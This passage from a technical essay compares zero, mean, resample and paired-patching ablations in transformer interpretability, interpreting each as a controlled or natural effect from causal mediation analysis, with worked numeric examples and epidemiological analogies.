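Nguyen and colleagues report that Geneletti (2007) defined an indirect effect as the total effect minus a direct effect of any kind, which would make the portion eliminated an indirect effect. They would reserve the term for changes in the mediator that imitate a response to the exposure. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* agrees that the natural direct effect has an indirect complement and the controlled direct effect has none. The head that outputs 3 on every prompt supports this narrower use of the term, because Geneletti's definition would give it an indirect effect of 9 even though the prompt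 has no influence on it.

The "indirect effect" in the survey by Mueller and colleagues, defined as Y(x) − Y(x, m) for any m, has the same problem. They cite Pearl, and Robins and Greenland, for the idea and say it measures the input's influence on the output. But if m is zero, nothing in the formula depends on how the input changes the component. For the head that always outputs 3, the formula gives 13 − 4 = 9. Vaidvanathan and colleagues require m to be the component's value on the baseline prompt, so their version gives zero for this head, as an indirect effect should. The survey's formula is still useful as a measure of the component's total effect on that prompt.

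An appendix to the survey sorts replacement values by what they depend on:

- **Input-dependent values** come from a prompt matched to the current one. To study subject-verb agreement, a researcher might run the model on "The key" and insert a neuron's value from "The keys", then measure the probability of "is" minus that of "are". This is the case in which the formula gives the total indirect effect.
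- **Class-dependent values** belong to one intervention for a whole class of outputs. The survey's example is a mask that researchers trained to stop a model from producing toxic text, which makes the same edit whatever the input.
- **Class- and input-independent values** include zeros and means. They are meant to remove everything a component encodes, whether or not it bears on the task.

Mueller and colleagues describe the matched prompts as precise but narrow. The prompts identify components that respond to grammatical number but miss others that the task needs, and they work best for contrasts between two options. The input-independent values identify more components but are less specific. For example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make "is" less likely after "The dog" without showing anything general about how the model handles agreement.

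These trade-offs arise partly because the methods have different estimands. Setting the component to a matched value measures how much of one contrast passes through it, while setting it to a constant on a single prompt measures how much the output depends on it for any reason. The survey also classifies resample ablation as input-independent, describing it as a mean with a sample size of one. That is accurate if the researcher draws one value and reuses it in every run, but not if they draw a new value for each run, because the value is then no longer constant.

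### How the effect changes with the constant

For the first invented head, the controlled direct effect is

(4 + m + m²) − m = 4 + m²

The m² comes from the term x·m², in which the prompt and the head act together. The table gives the results for four constants.

| Constant m | Drop on the clean prompt | Drop on the counterfactual prompt | Controlled direct effect | Portion eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
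| 0 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 13 | 2 |
| 4 | −8 | −3 | 20 | −5 |

At m = 1, the head keeps its ordinary value on the counterfactual prompt, so the drop on that prompt is zero. The controlled direct effect equals the natural direct effect of 5, and the portion eliminated equals the total indirect effect of 10. At m = 3, the head keeps its ordinary value on the clean prompt, and the portion eliminated equals the pure indirect effect of 2. At m = 4, which the head produces on neither prompt, the ablation increases the prompt's effect from 15 to 20.

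If the prompt and the head did not interact, the metric would be a function of the prompt plus a function of the head's output. The controlled direct effect would then be the same at every constant, and the portion eliminated would equal the indirect effect. But the drop on the clean prompt would still depend on m. For instance, if the metric were 4x + m, setting the head to zero would lower it by 3 on the clean prompt and by 1 on the counterfactual prompt. The indirect effect is 2, the difference between the two drops. So even without interactions, an ablation on a single prompt doesn't generally measure mediation.

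### Why zero is arbitrary for most components

If the result depends on the constant, the researcher needs a reason to choose one value over another. Mueller and colleagues point out that zero has no inherent meaning as an activation. A neuron's default value may be something else, and zero may lie outside the range that later layers normally receive. Miller and colleagues also call zero arbitrary and warn that it can take the model far from its usual activations.

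Zeroing a head could give different results in two versions of a model that compute the same function. A GPT-2 head averages vectors from the positions it attends to, with weights that sum to one. Each vector includes the same learned bias, so the bias contributes the same amount to the head's output on every prompt. A programmer could move this fixed part from the head to the attention layer's own bias without changing what the model computes. Zeroing the head would remove the fixed part in the original version but not in the new one.

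The invented head behaves in the same way. If it outputs 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 3, and the later layers add the missing 1 back, every ordinary run gives the same result as before. But setting the head to zero now has the effect that setting it to 1 had in the original, so the drop on the clean prompt changes from 12 to 10, and the controlled direct effect changes from 4 to 5.

Good controls don't remove this dependence on the constant. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* zeroes each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, picks the five with the largest effects, and tests them on held-out data. Their average effect was larger than that of nearly all of 1,000 random sets of control heads, including sets matched by layer (p = 0.001), and the rankings of all the heads on the two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974. This is good evidence that zeroing these five heads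 has a larger effect than zeroing comparable ones. But the control heads were also zeroed, so the test doesn't show whether the same five would have the largest effects if the heads were set to another constant.

### When zero is a meaningful reference

Fixing a mediator at a constant makes sense when someone might actually set it to that value. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a city whose injury-prevention programme taught parents, among other things, to turn down their water heaters, so that fewer small children suffered burns. The city now plans to send technicians to set every heater to a safe temperature of at most 120°F, and wants to know whether the programme would still be useful. The controlled direct effect with water temperature fixed at 120°F answers this. Engineers do the equivalent to a network when they prune it, permanently deleting a head to make the model smaller. The pruned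 model runs with that head at zero on every prompt, so the controlled direct effect at zero measures how strongly the pruned model would still distinguish the clean prompt from the counterfactual one, whether or not zero is a typical output of the head.

Zero can also mean that something is absent. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, called features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), each feature has a coefficient that is positive where the feature is active and zero elsewhere. Subtracting a feature's contribution therefore sets its coefficient to the value it already has wherever the feature is inactive. This is much easier to interpret than zeroing an attention head, although what counts as absent depends on the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained from a different random seed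 may divide the same activations into different features, and the paper tests whether removing the matched features has the same effect on the model as removing the originals.

The architecture can also give a reason to use zero. In the model described in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), the input can affect the output only through a set of concept representations. When all of them are set to zero, the output is the same for every input, and the researchers measure a concept's effect from this baseline by switching it on while the others stay at zero. The controlled direct effect of the input with every concept at zero is therefore zero, and the portion eliminated is the entire total effect. The same would be true at any other fixed setting of the concepts, so zero is a usable baseline but not the only one. Zeroing a single head in an ordinary transformer does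 not guarantee a constant output, because the residual stream carries information around the head.

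## Mean ablation: a constant that usually no prompt produces

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Circuit researchers often prefer it to zero ablation because it keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal. The researcher computes the average once and inserts it into every run. Because the inserted vector is constant, comparing two prompts with the component held at its mean gives a controlled direct effect, as with zero ablation.

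In the invented example from the earlier sections, the metric is Y(x, m) = 4x + m + x·m², and the head outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual prompt. If the reference set contains both prompts equally often, the head's mean output is 2. Setting the head to 2 lowers the metric on the clean prompt from 16 to 10 and raises it on the counterfactual prompt from 1 to 2. The controlled direct effect at the mean is therefore 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 4 at zero.

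### Why the mean gives no natural effect

A natural effect uses a value that the component takes on one of the two prompts. This head outputs 1 or 3 and never 2, so the run with the head at 2 is not part of any natural effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues likewise argue that the mean ablations in the indirect object study don't define a pure indirect effect, because no input produces the inserted activation. In their own experiments, they paired each clean prompt with a single counterfactual prompt.

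The mean of a set of vectors can be very unlike any of them. Suppose a head writes a different vector for each of 100 names, and these vectors are perpendicular to each other and equal in length. Their mean is a tenth as long as any of them and points equally toward all 100 vectors.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method that tests explanations of a network by replacing activations with randomly drawn ones, describes two ways mean ablation could mislead. In the first example, a module is unimportant on the data under study, but the model gives larger outputs when the module is set to its mean, a value it never takes in practice. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on a subset of the data where the model's outputs are already too high, but looks like an improvement where they are too low. In the second example, a model trained with dropout normally relies on module 2 but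 switches to module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. If module 2's mean is also zero, mean ablation triggers the switch and module 2 seems irrelevant. Replacing module 2's output with a random draw from its usual outputs would not trigger the switch, so performance would fall.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, are more concerned with whether a replacement gives the later layers wrong information than with whether its value is unnatural. For example, it may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, which they call spoofing. The components of a network almost determine one another, so nearly any replacement, even a natural value copied from another prompt, creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. A mean may misinform the later layers less than a natural value does. In the example with 100 names, the natural value from another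 prompt would strongly suggest one wrong name, while the mean favours none.

### The output at the mean and the mean output

Mean ablation also differs from resample ablation, which inserts the component's value from a randomly drawn prompt. Running the model on the component's average value is not the same as running it on each value and averaging the outputs.

To find the gap, write μ for the component's mean and approximate the metric near μ by a quadratic:

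Y(x, m) ≈ Y(x, μ) + (m − μ)·Y′ + ½(m − μ)²·Y″

Here Y′ and Y″ are the slope and the curvature of the metric in m, both taken at μ with the prompt x fixed. Now average both sides over the values in the reference set. The deviations m − μ average to zero, so the slope term disappears. The squared deviations average to the variance. Therefore

Average output − output at the average ≈ ½ × curvature × variance

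On the clean prompt, the invented head's metric is 4 + m + m², which has a curvature of 2. The values 1 and 3 have a variance of 1, so the formula gives a gap of 1, which is exact because the metric is quadratic. Direct calculation gives the same gap, since the metric is 10 at m = 2 and averages 11 over m = 1 and m = 3, where it is 6 and 16. The drop is 6 with mean ablation and 5 on average with random draws. If the metric curved downward, mean ablation would give the smaller drop, so neither method always gives the larger one.

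A real head outputs a vector, and the gap then depends on the curvature in every pair of entries and on how much those entries vary together. It is exactly zero in two cases:

- The metric is a straight-line function of the component's output over the relevant range.
- The component has the same output on every prompt in the reference set.

The two can also agree by coincidence, if upward curvature in one region cancels downward curvature in another.

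In the straight-line case, the drop from mean ablation equals the average total indirect effect of switching to each prompt in the reference set. Mean ablation then measures an average of natural effects, even if no prompt produces the mean.

A component's direct effect on a logit meets the straight-line condition as long as the final normalisation factor stays fixed, but its total effect generally doesn't, because the later layers are nonlinear.

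Curvature in m and interaction between the component and the prompt are separate problems, so checking for one doesn't test for the other. If the metric were 4x + m + x·m, the gap would be zero, but the controlled direct effect would be 4 + m, which depends on the constant. If the metric were 4x + m², the controlled direct effect would be 4 at every constant, but the output at the mean would be 1 below the average output on both prompts.

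### What each reference set leaves in place

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of reference set decides what is removed. Miller and colleagues originally recommended mean ablation for researchers who want to find the circuit that picks a name once the context calls for one, and zero ablation for those who also want the mechanism that decides to output a name. A reader of their LessWrong post objected that an average over ordinary web text should work as well as zero for the second purpose, so "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

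For the indirect object task, the main options are:

| Average over | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Only what the component outputs on text of any kind |
| Clean prompts | Everything the task prompts share, including the fact that a name is repeated |
| Prompts with three unrelated names | The sentence structure and the need for a name, but not the repetition |
| Each token position separately | In addition, whatever depends only on the position |
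| Each template separately | In addition, the grammatical role of each position |

A researcher can combine the refinements in the last two rows with any of the reference sets above them, as long as the prompts line up word for word.

A tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues examined shows why averaging by position matters. Its weights were compiled from a program instead of trained, and it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position. That information is the same for every input, so averaging separately at each position would preserve it, but a single average over all positions would not.

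Whether the mean is taken over clean or counterfactual prompts may matter less for single components. Li and Janson used each kind of mean to rank the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating them on the indirect object task. They then compared both rankings with the one from patching in values from counterfactual prompts. The rank correlation was 0.825 for the mean over clean prompts and 0.833 for the mean over counterfactual prompts, though particular heads could still differ a lot.

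### The procedure in the indirect object study

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one head at one token position at a time with a mean over a carefully chosen reference set. They had rejected zero because it was arbitrary and gave noisy results. The noise may arise because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias term.

They computed the means from their counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names, averaging each head's output at each position over sentences from the same template. If a head normally writes a particular name, its average no longer identifies that name, but it still carries the information that the output is a name.

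They didn't average over the task's own sentences because every one of them repeats a name, so the average would have kept the fact of repetition, which the circuit detects. It could also have kept the position where the repeated name first occurs, since that position is the same in all task sentences with the same name order. Their experiments indicate that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the repeated name and this position, and that the position has the larger effect. Sentences with three unrelated names have no repeated name, so an average over them keeps neither the repetition nor the position.

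They averaged within templates for a different reason. The fifth word might be a name in one template and a verb in another, so averaging across templates would blur grammatical information unrelated to choosing between the names.

The number of sentences in the average also affects the result. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced everything outside it with means. Miller and colleagues estimated that the original reference set had about seven sentences per template, and found that the percentage keeps rising as the set grows. They attribute this to the particular names in a small set, which still influence the mean and push the model toward those wrong answers.

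The gap formula fits this explanation. An average of n random draws has 1/n the variance of a single draw, so ablating with such averages gives a mean output that differs from the output at the true mean by 1/n of the full gap. For the invented head, averages of four draws would give 10.25 on the clean prompt, between 11 for single draws and 10 for the true mean. Miller and colleagues also found lower scores with resampling, which corresponds to n = 1, than with means. We would expect both results if the logit difference mostly curves downward in the activations outside the circuit, though nobody seems to have measured that curvature directly.

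### A separate constant for each template

When each template has its own mean, the replacement is no longer one constant. It is a rule that assigns a constant to each type of prompt. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the prompt and partial if it can depend on it. By this definition, the procedure of Wang and colleagues is partial, because the inserted value reveals which template the prompt uses. (Li and Janson's own formula for it takes one average over all counterfactual prompts and leaves out the templates.)

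The earlier results still hold within a template. Swapping the two names doesn't change the template, so both prompts receive the same constant and their difference is a controlled direct effect at that template's mean. Averaging over the whole dataset therefore mixes controlled direct effects at different constants, one for each template.

Suppose the invented head outputs 1 and 3 in one template, as before, and 5 and 7 in another. The template means are 2 and 6, and the overall mean is 4. The controlled direct effect is 4 + m², so the template means give 8 and 40, which average 24. The overall mean gives 20 in both templates. In the original template, 20 is more than the total effect of 15, because 4 is higher than either of the head's outputs there.

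If the clean and counterfactual prompts come from different templates, the comparison is no longer a controlled direct effect, because the component changes from one template's mean to the other's along with the prompt. With the clean prompt from the original template, the difference is Y(1, 2) − Y(0, 6) = 10 − 6 = 4, which does not equal the controlled direct effect at either constant.

### Is the mean only a cheap stand-in for resampling?

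Another comment on the forum post asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resample ablation that takes less compute. The commenter argued that a clearly stated question determines which ablation to use. Zero ablation suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Mean ablation approximates resampling, which approximates the model's expected behaviour over some distribution of inputs.

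The reply was that resampling takes no more compute than using a mean, since both replace activations with other values. It added that the mean is also useful, because a resampled value biases the model toward one particular wrong output. The commenter then explained that they had meant a more compute-intensive version, which would run the model with every possible replacement and average the outputs. A single draw and the mean both approximate that average with less compute.

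For the invented head, the average output on the clean prompt is 11. Mean ablation gives 10 every time, an error of 1. A single draw gives 6 or 16, an error of 5 either way. Averaging n draws reduces the expected squared error to 25/n, so it takes more than 25 draws to beat mean ablation's squared error of 1. With more draws, the expected error keeps falling towards zero, while the error of mean ablation stays the same. McGrath and colleagues also found large differences between individual replacements and warned that resampling needs a fairly large sample.

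Some evidence supports the point about bias, but it depends on how the researcher draws the replacements. In a test of a circuit that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays, Miller and colleagues report 33% accuracy with mean ablation, the rate expected from guessing, and 0% with resampling. If the sports were equally common, an independent draw would come from an athlete in the right sport about a third of the time. A score of zero suggests that the replacements always came from a different sport, so the resampling was probably closer to patching from a chosen counterfactual than to random replacement.

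Replacing components with constants can also mislead researchers who ablate many components at once to find the smallest circuit that still works. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that the search can find sets of important components whose errors under zero or mean ablation happen to cancel, so the remaining circuit looks sufficient. The commenter recommends ablating at random instead, which should make such cancellations harder to exploit.

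Someone pruning a network may want to know the output at the mean. Li and Janson mention methods that replace a removed block with a trained constant, and an engineer could likewise add a deleted head's mean output to the layer's bias. An average over random replacements would not describe how that smaller model behaves.

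## Copying the value from a paired prompt: natural direct and indirect effects

Paired patching replaces a component's output with its output on the matched prompt of the pair. The result is a natural effect because the model itself computes the copied value when the feature under study is different, whereas a component may never output zero or its own mean. Comparing the run on the clean prompt with the copied value in place, Y(x, M(x')), to the clean run gives the total indirect effect, which passes through the component, and comparing it to the counterfactual run gives the natural direct effect, which bypasses the component.

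For the invented head, the metric Y(x, m) = 4x + m + x·m² is 16 on the clean run, 6 on the patched run and 1 on the counterfactual run. The total indirect effect is 16 − 6 = 10, and the natural direct effect is 6 − 1 = 5. If a paper reports only the drop of 10 and the clean and counterfactual scores, readers can still calculate the direct effect as (16 − 1) − 10 = 5.

The same edit appeared earlier as an ablation with the constant 1, but here the inserted value would change with the counterfactual prompt.

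### Noising and denoising

Interpretability researchers call this procedure noising because it puts a value from the counterfactual (or "corrupted") prompt into a clean run. Denoising puts the component's clean value into a counterfactual run. The resulting rise in the metric is the pure indirect effect, which is 3 − 1 = 2 for the invented head.

The four runs fit in a small table:

| | Head at its clean value, 3 | Head at its counterfactual value, 1 |
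|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 16 | 6 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 3 | 1 |

The differences along the rows, 10 and 2, are the indirect effects. The differences down the columns, 13 and 5, are the direct effects with the head held at each value.

Noising and denoising move the head between the same two values, but the term x·m² is active only on the clean prompt, so the head matters more there. The gap between the two results is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

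Interaction = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x', M(x)) + Y(x') = 16 − 6 − 3 + 1 = 8

The total effect of 15 then splits into a natural direct effect of 5, a pure indirect effect of 2 and an interaction of 8. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this decomposition for attention heads and MLPs in a transformer, following a result by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The interaction arises only when the head and the rest of the model both have their clean values. Noising counts it as part of the head's effect and denoising leaves it out, so two researchers could both measure correctly and still credit the head with different amounts, 10 with noising and 2 with denoising.

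Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, describe noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. If a behaviour appears only when heads A and B both have their clean values, noising either head alone destroys the behaviour, but denoising either alone doesn't restore it. If either clean head is enough, noising one alone leaves the behaviour intact, and denoising one alone restores it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Nanda with describing this pattern in transformers.

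The labels also depend on which prompt the researcher calls clean. If x and x' swap roles and the metric stays the same, the noising run becomes the denoising run and the effect changes sign. The names also vary between papers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the noising result, while Pearl used it for the denoising result. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of gender bias, calls the noising formula a "controlled" effect because the researchers force the replacement. Under the definitions used here, it is the total indirect effect because the inserted value is the one the component takes on the other input.

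### Two states that no patient can be in

Epidemiologists have argued about natural effects for decades, largely over the mixed quantity Y(x, M(x')). For a patient, this is the outcome with treatment while the mediator stays at the level it would have had without treatment. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, object that this joins two logically incompatible states. No patient can supply the mixed outcome, because nobody is both treated and untreated. An ordinary trial also leaves one outcome unobserved for each patient, but patients who received the other treatment can supply it.

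Researchers who estimate it anyway usually take the average outcome of treated patients at each level of the mediator and weight these averages by how common each level is among untreated patients. This is valid if a patient's outcome under treatment, at any fixed level of the mediator, is statistically independent of the level the mediator would have had without treatment. Statisticians call this condition cross-world independence. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), no physical experiment can ensure it.

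Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, use knee replacement to show how the condition can fail. The operation may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. Andrews and Didelez imagine a gene that slows walking by damaging natural knees and also causes bad scars after surgery. The gene doesn't affect artificial knees, so among patients who have had the operation it isn't linked to walking speed. But people who would walk slowly without the operation would also scar badly if they had it.

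Some invented numbers show the resulting error. Half the patients carry the gene. Without surgery, carriers walk slowly and everyone else walks normally. With surgery, half of each group walks normally. Quality of life is 8 for normal walkers without scars and 4 for everyone else. If every patient had the operation but kept their no-surgery walking speed, carriers would score 4 and the others 8, for an average of 6. The estimate from group averages is 5, because operated patients average 6 if they walk normally and 4 if they walk slowly, and half of the unoperated patients walk at each speed.

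A variable that responds to the treatment and affects both the mediator and the outcome causes a similar problem, even when it is measured. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* estimates natural effects of bystander CPR after cardiac arrest, with the return of circulation as the mediator. The study calls the assumption that no such variable exists its most restrictive. Initial heart rhythm doesn't satisfy this assumption, because responders record it after compressions have begun and the compressions may already have changed it.

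In a transformer, nearly every earlier layer is a variable of this kind, because it responds to the prompt and its output reaches later layers both through the component under study and by paths that bypass it. If we could observe only ordinary runs, natural effects would be as hard to estimate as they are in studies of patients.

But a researcher can execute the mixed run. Andrews and Didelez, citing Robins and Greenland, say that checking cross-world independence in people would take a "crossover trial without carryover effects". Running a network twice amounts to such a trial. The researcher computes the equivalent of the 6 for each prompt instead of inferring it from group averages, so the independence condition isn't needed. Vig and colleagues made this point when they brought the method to language models, noting that researchers can produce the model's output on the same text under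 any intervention.

Epidemiologists also object to natural effects on practical grounds, and being able to run the network with the copied value answers only part of that objection. Naimi and colleagues discuss hormone therapy after menopause. Women on the therapy get more mammograms, so doctors find more of their breast cancers. A clinic can order mammograms for a defined group of women, but it can't give untreated women the mammograms they would have had on hormone therapy. Naimi and colleagues therefore think natural effects can't guide policy and recommend controlled direct effects. Researchers can make the corresponding edit to a network, but only for prompts with a stated counterfactual. For an engineer who wants to delete a head permanently, the controlled direct effect at zero is more useful.

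The recommendation is less compelling when the aim is to explain a mechanism. Naimi and colleagues doubt that this aim is sufficient for epidemiology, which exists to improve health. But much interpretability research has this aim, and the natural effect measures how much of a specific change in behaviour passes through a specific component.

### The first study of natural effects in language models

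In 2020, Vig and colleagues described mediation analysis as an unexplored approach to deep language models. They cite one earlier application to black-box models, which covered only total and controlled direct effects in simple settings. Besides the neurons in the "nurse" and "man" experiment, they studied attention heads, using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation, "was caring", makes "she" refer to the nurse, while the other, "was screaming", makes it refer to the farmer. The counterfactual prompt changes "she" to "he".

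The mediator in this experiment was a head's attention pattern, the weights that the head assigns to earlier words when it processes the pronoun. Vig and colleagues replaced these weights and computed the head's output from the new ones. This changes less than replacing the whole output, because the vectors being averaged still come from the current prompt. They otherwise measured the direct and indirect effects as they had for neurons.

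A few heads in the middle of the network produced most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, replacing the attention patterns of 10 heads had as large an effect as replacing those of all 144. The first six heads the search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. In every GPT-2 model except the smallest, replacing all the attention patterns together had a larger effect than changing the pronoun while holding the patterns fixed.

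More surprisingly, the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect nearly added up to the total effect, which they need not do in a nonlinear model. The sum is exact only if the interaction is zero, so that moving the head has the same effect on either prompt. An appendix tests this by plotting the two indirect effects, one for each prompt, against each other for all heads and examples. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of zero and an R² of 0.78, so the two effects were about equal on average, with a fair amount of scatter for individual heads and sentences.

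The near-equality is probably due partly to the small size of the effects. Vig and colleagues measured bias as a ratio of two probabilities, and changing the pronoun raised this ratio by only about 25% in GPT-2 small. If the direct and indirect routes each multiplied the ratio by 1.118, they would raise it by 25% together and by 11.8% each separately, which adds up to 23.6%. An interaction that comes only from multiplying ratios would hardly be visible when the effects are this small.

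In Vig and colleagues' neuron experiment, changing "nurse" to "man" and similar edits raised the ratio about 112-fold on average in GPT-2 small. Replacing all the neurons at once reproduced this effect, but the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically. Some of this synergy may come from the metric. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1 alone, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. On a logarithmic scale, such as the logit difference, the same two effects would add.

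### When the two directions disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising much more widely. They patched each attention head in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, averaged each head's effect over the prompt pairs in both directions, and ranked the heads by each average. The rank correlation between the two lists is 1 if they put the heads in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In GPT-2 small it varied widely between tasks:

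| Task | How the counterfactual prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | the two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | the gendered wording changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | the year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | all the names are replaced by unrelated ones | 0.509 |

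In the greater-than task, the model reads a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The rank correlation fell to 0.10 for this task in GPT-2 XL, and to 0.15 for the indirect object task with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium. Rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many that do almost nothing, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in how those heads are ordered.

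The disagreement also affects the heads that matter most. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined GPT-2 small in detail on 1,000 pairs, each with a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt that uses unrelated names. The table gives the effects for four heads from the known circuit, in units of logit difference. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
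| L9H9 | Name Mover | 0.294 | 2.575 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | −0.473 | 1.085 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 |
| L5H5 | Induction, helps to detect the repeated name | 1.082 | 0.020 |

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Its clean output favours "Mary", so inserting it into the counterfactual run raises the metric a lot. Removing it from the clean run lowers the metric only a little, because the effect of its output depends on what the other heads are doing. L9H6 has a negative noising score, so the model does slightly better on the clean prompt without this head's normal output.

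The other two heads show the reverse pattern, and the counterfactual prompts seem to explain it. L8H6 steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name. But the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the counterfactual prompt contains neither name, so the Name Movers can only copy names such as "Alice" or "Robert", wherever L8H6 steers them. The design therefore nearly guarantees L8H6's denoising score of about zero, and the score isn't evidence that the head is unimportant. The same applies to L5H5, which helps supply the information that L8H6 uses.

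For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean, so a typical head's effect on one sentence could be far from its average. With 1,000 pairs, the means are still precise (2.575 ± 0.073 for L9H9).

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive the size of the interaction, which is the product of how far the component's output moves between the prompts, how far the rest of the stream moves, and how strongly the later layers curve along those two directions. For the invented head, the output moves by 2, the prompt moves by 1, and the relevant curvature is 2m, which averages 4 as m goes from 1 to 3. The product is 8, as before. If any factor is zero, noising and denoising agree. In 99 of 129 small transformers that programmers compiled from code to test interpretability methods, the interaction was practically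 zero for every component and input pair. Testing a patching method only on such models would not show which of the two effects it estimates.

*Slaying the Hydra* tries to recover the importance of heads like L9H9 by limiting how later heads respond. Under ordinary noising, the Name Movers as a group scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When the researchers repeated the measurement with various sets of later heads held at their clean values and averaged the results, the Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The new ranking fits what the heads do in an intact run, but the estimand has changed, because holding a later head fixed removes whatever part of the effect went through it. If the researchers held every later component fixed, they would measure the direct effect of the noised component, not of the prompt.

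### Patching many heads at once

Natural effects are defined the same way for a set of components. The researcher inserts the counterfactual values of all the components in the same run, and the drop is the total indirect effect through the set. Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of attention heads roughly predicted their joint effect, with differences of 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model.

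On the indirect object task, the prediction fails. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched the circuit's 26 heads together, using values from the prompts with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Without interaction, patching all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but the actual drop was 3.68, which is less than for the circuit alone. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is patched.

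The total indirect effect through a set of heads is the difference between two runs, and adding heads to the set changes one of those runs. The effect is not a sum of contributions from each head, so a larger set can produce a smaller drop.

### Designing the prompt pair

Running the model twice removes the obstacle that epidemiologists face, but the researcher still has to choose x'. For ablations with a constant, averaged over the indirect object dataset, this choice mattered little. It matters much more for natural effects, because the inserted value comes from x'.

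A component that has the same output on both prompts gets an indirect effect of zero in both directions, however much the model relies on it. For example, swapping the names turns "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The second name is the repeated one in both prompts, so a head that passes on only the position of the repeated name should have nearly the same output on each, and patching it should change little. This is probably why noising with swapped names leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues report, although L5H5 ranks second when the counterfactual uses unrelated names. Changing only who gives the drink, from John to Mary, would change the position of the repeated name, so patching such heads should then have a larger effect.

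Mirrored pairs can also hide a difference between noising and denoising. Suppose noising gives 10 and denoising gives 2 on a pair whose clean prompt has the answer "Mary". If we instead treat the "John" prompt as clean and score "John" minus "Mary", the two patched runs stay the same but swap roles, and the metric changes sign, so noising gives 2 and denoising gives 10. A dataset that contains both versions averages 6 for noising and 6 for denoising, and the two averages would be equal however large the interaction was.

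Large random samples of swapped-name prompts come close to this balance, which may explain much of the correlation of 0.919. The same would hold for the agreement task if half the clean prompts are singular and half are plural. Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the two prompts in each pair. They have some evidence that distance matters. When they gradually moved six heads from their clean to their counterfactual values, using pairs with unrelated names, the interaction grew roughly in proportion. Both explanations could be right. Comparing the two directions on individual pairs, as Vig and colleagues did in their plot, could distinguish them, but comparing averages can't.

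A pair that differs in too many ways causes the opposite problem, because the natural effect then covers all the differences. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, describe this problem for toxic language, which is more common on some topics, such as politics. A component that only responds to the topic could seem responsible for toxicity. When they used statistical weights to adjust for topic in two language models, the estimated responsibility for toxic output became more evenly spread across the MLPs. These experiments were preliminary and used only three broad topic clusters. In paired patching, a researcher can address the same problem by writing both prompts on the same topic, so that the copied value differs only in what is being studied.

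## Drawing the replacement at random: resample ablation and interventional effects

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its value on a prompt drawn at random, independently of the current one. A head that would have passed on "Mary" might therefore pass on "John" or "Alice" instead. The estimand is an average over such draws.

Epidemiologists also use random draws and call the resulting quantities interventional effects. Their procedure differs from resample ablation in one of the two runs they compare, which changes what the result means.

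### Effects defined by a random draw

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, define a direct effect as the effect of changing the treatment while the mediator is drawn from the same distribution with and without the treatment. The mediator's value can still differ between patients. They call this the standardized direct effect, after the way statisticians compare death rates in two towns. A town with more old people has a higher death rate even if people of each age are equally healthy in both towns, so statisticians calculate both rates using the same age distribution.

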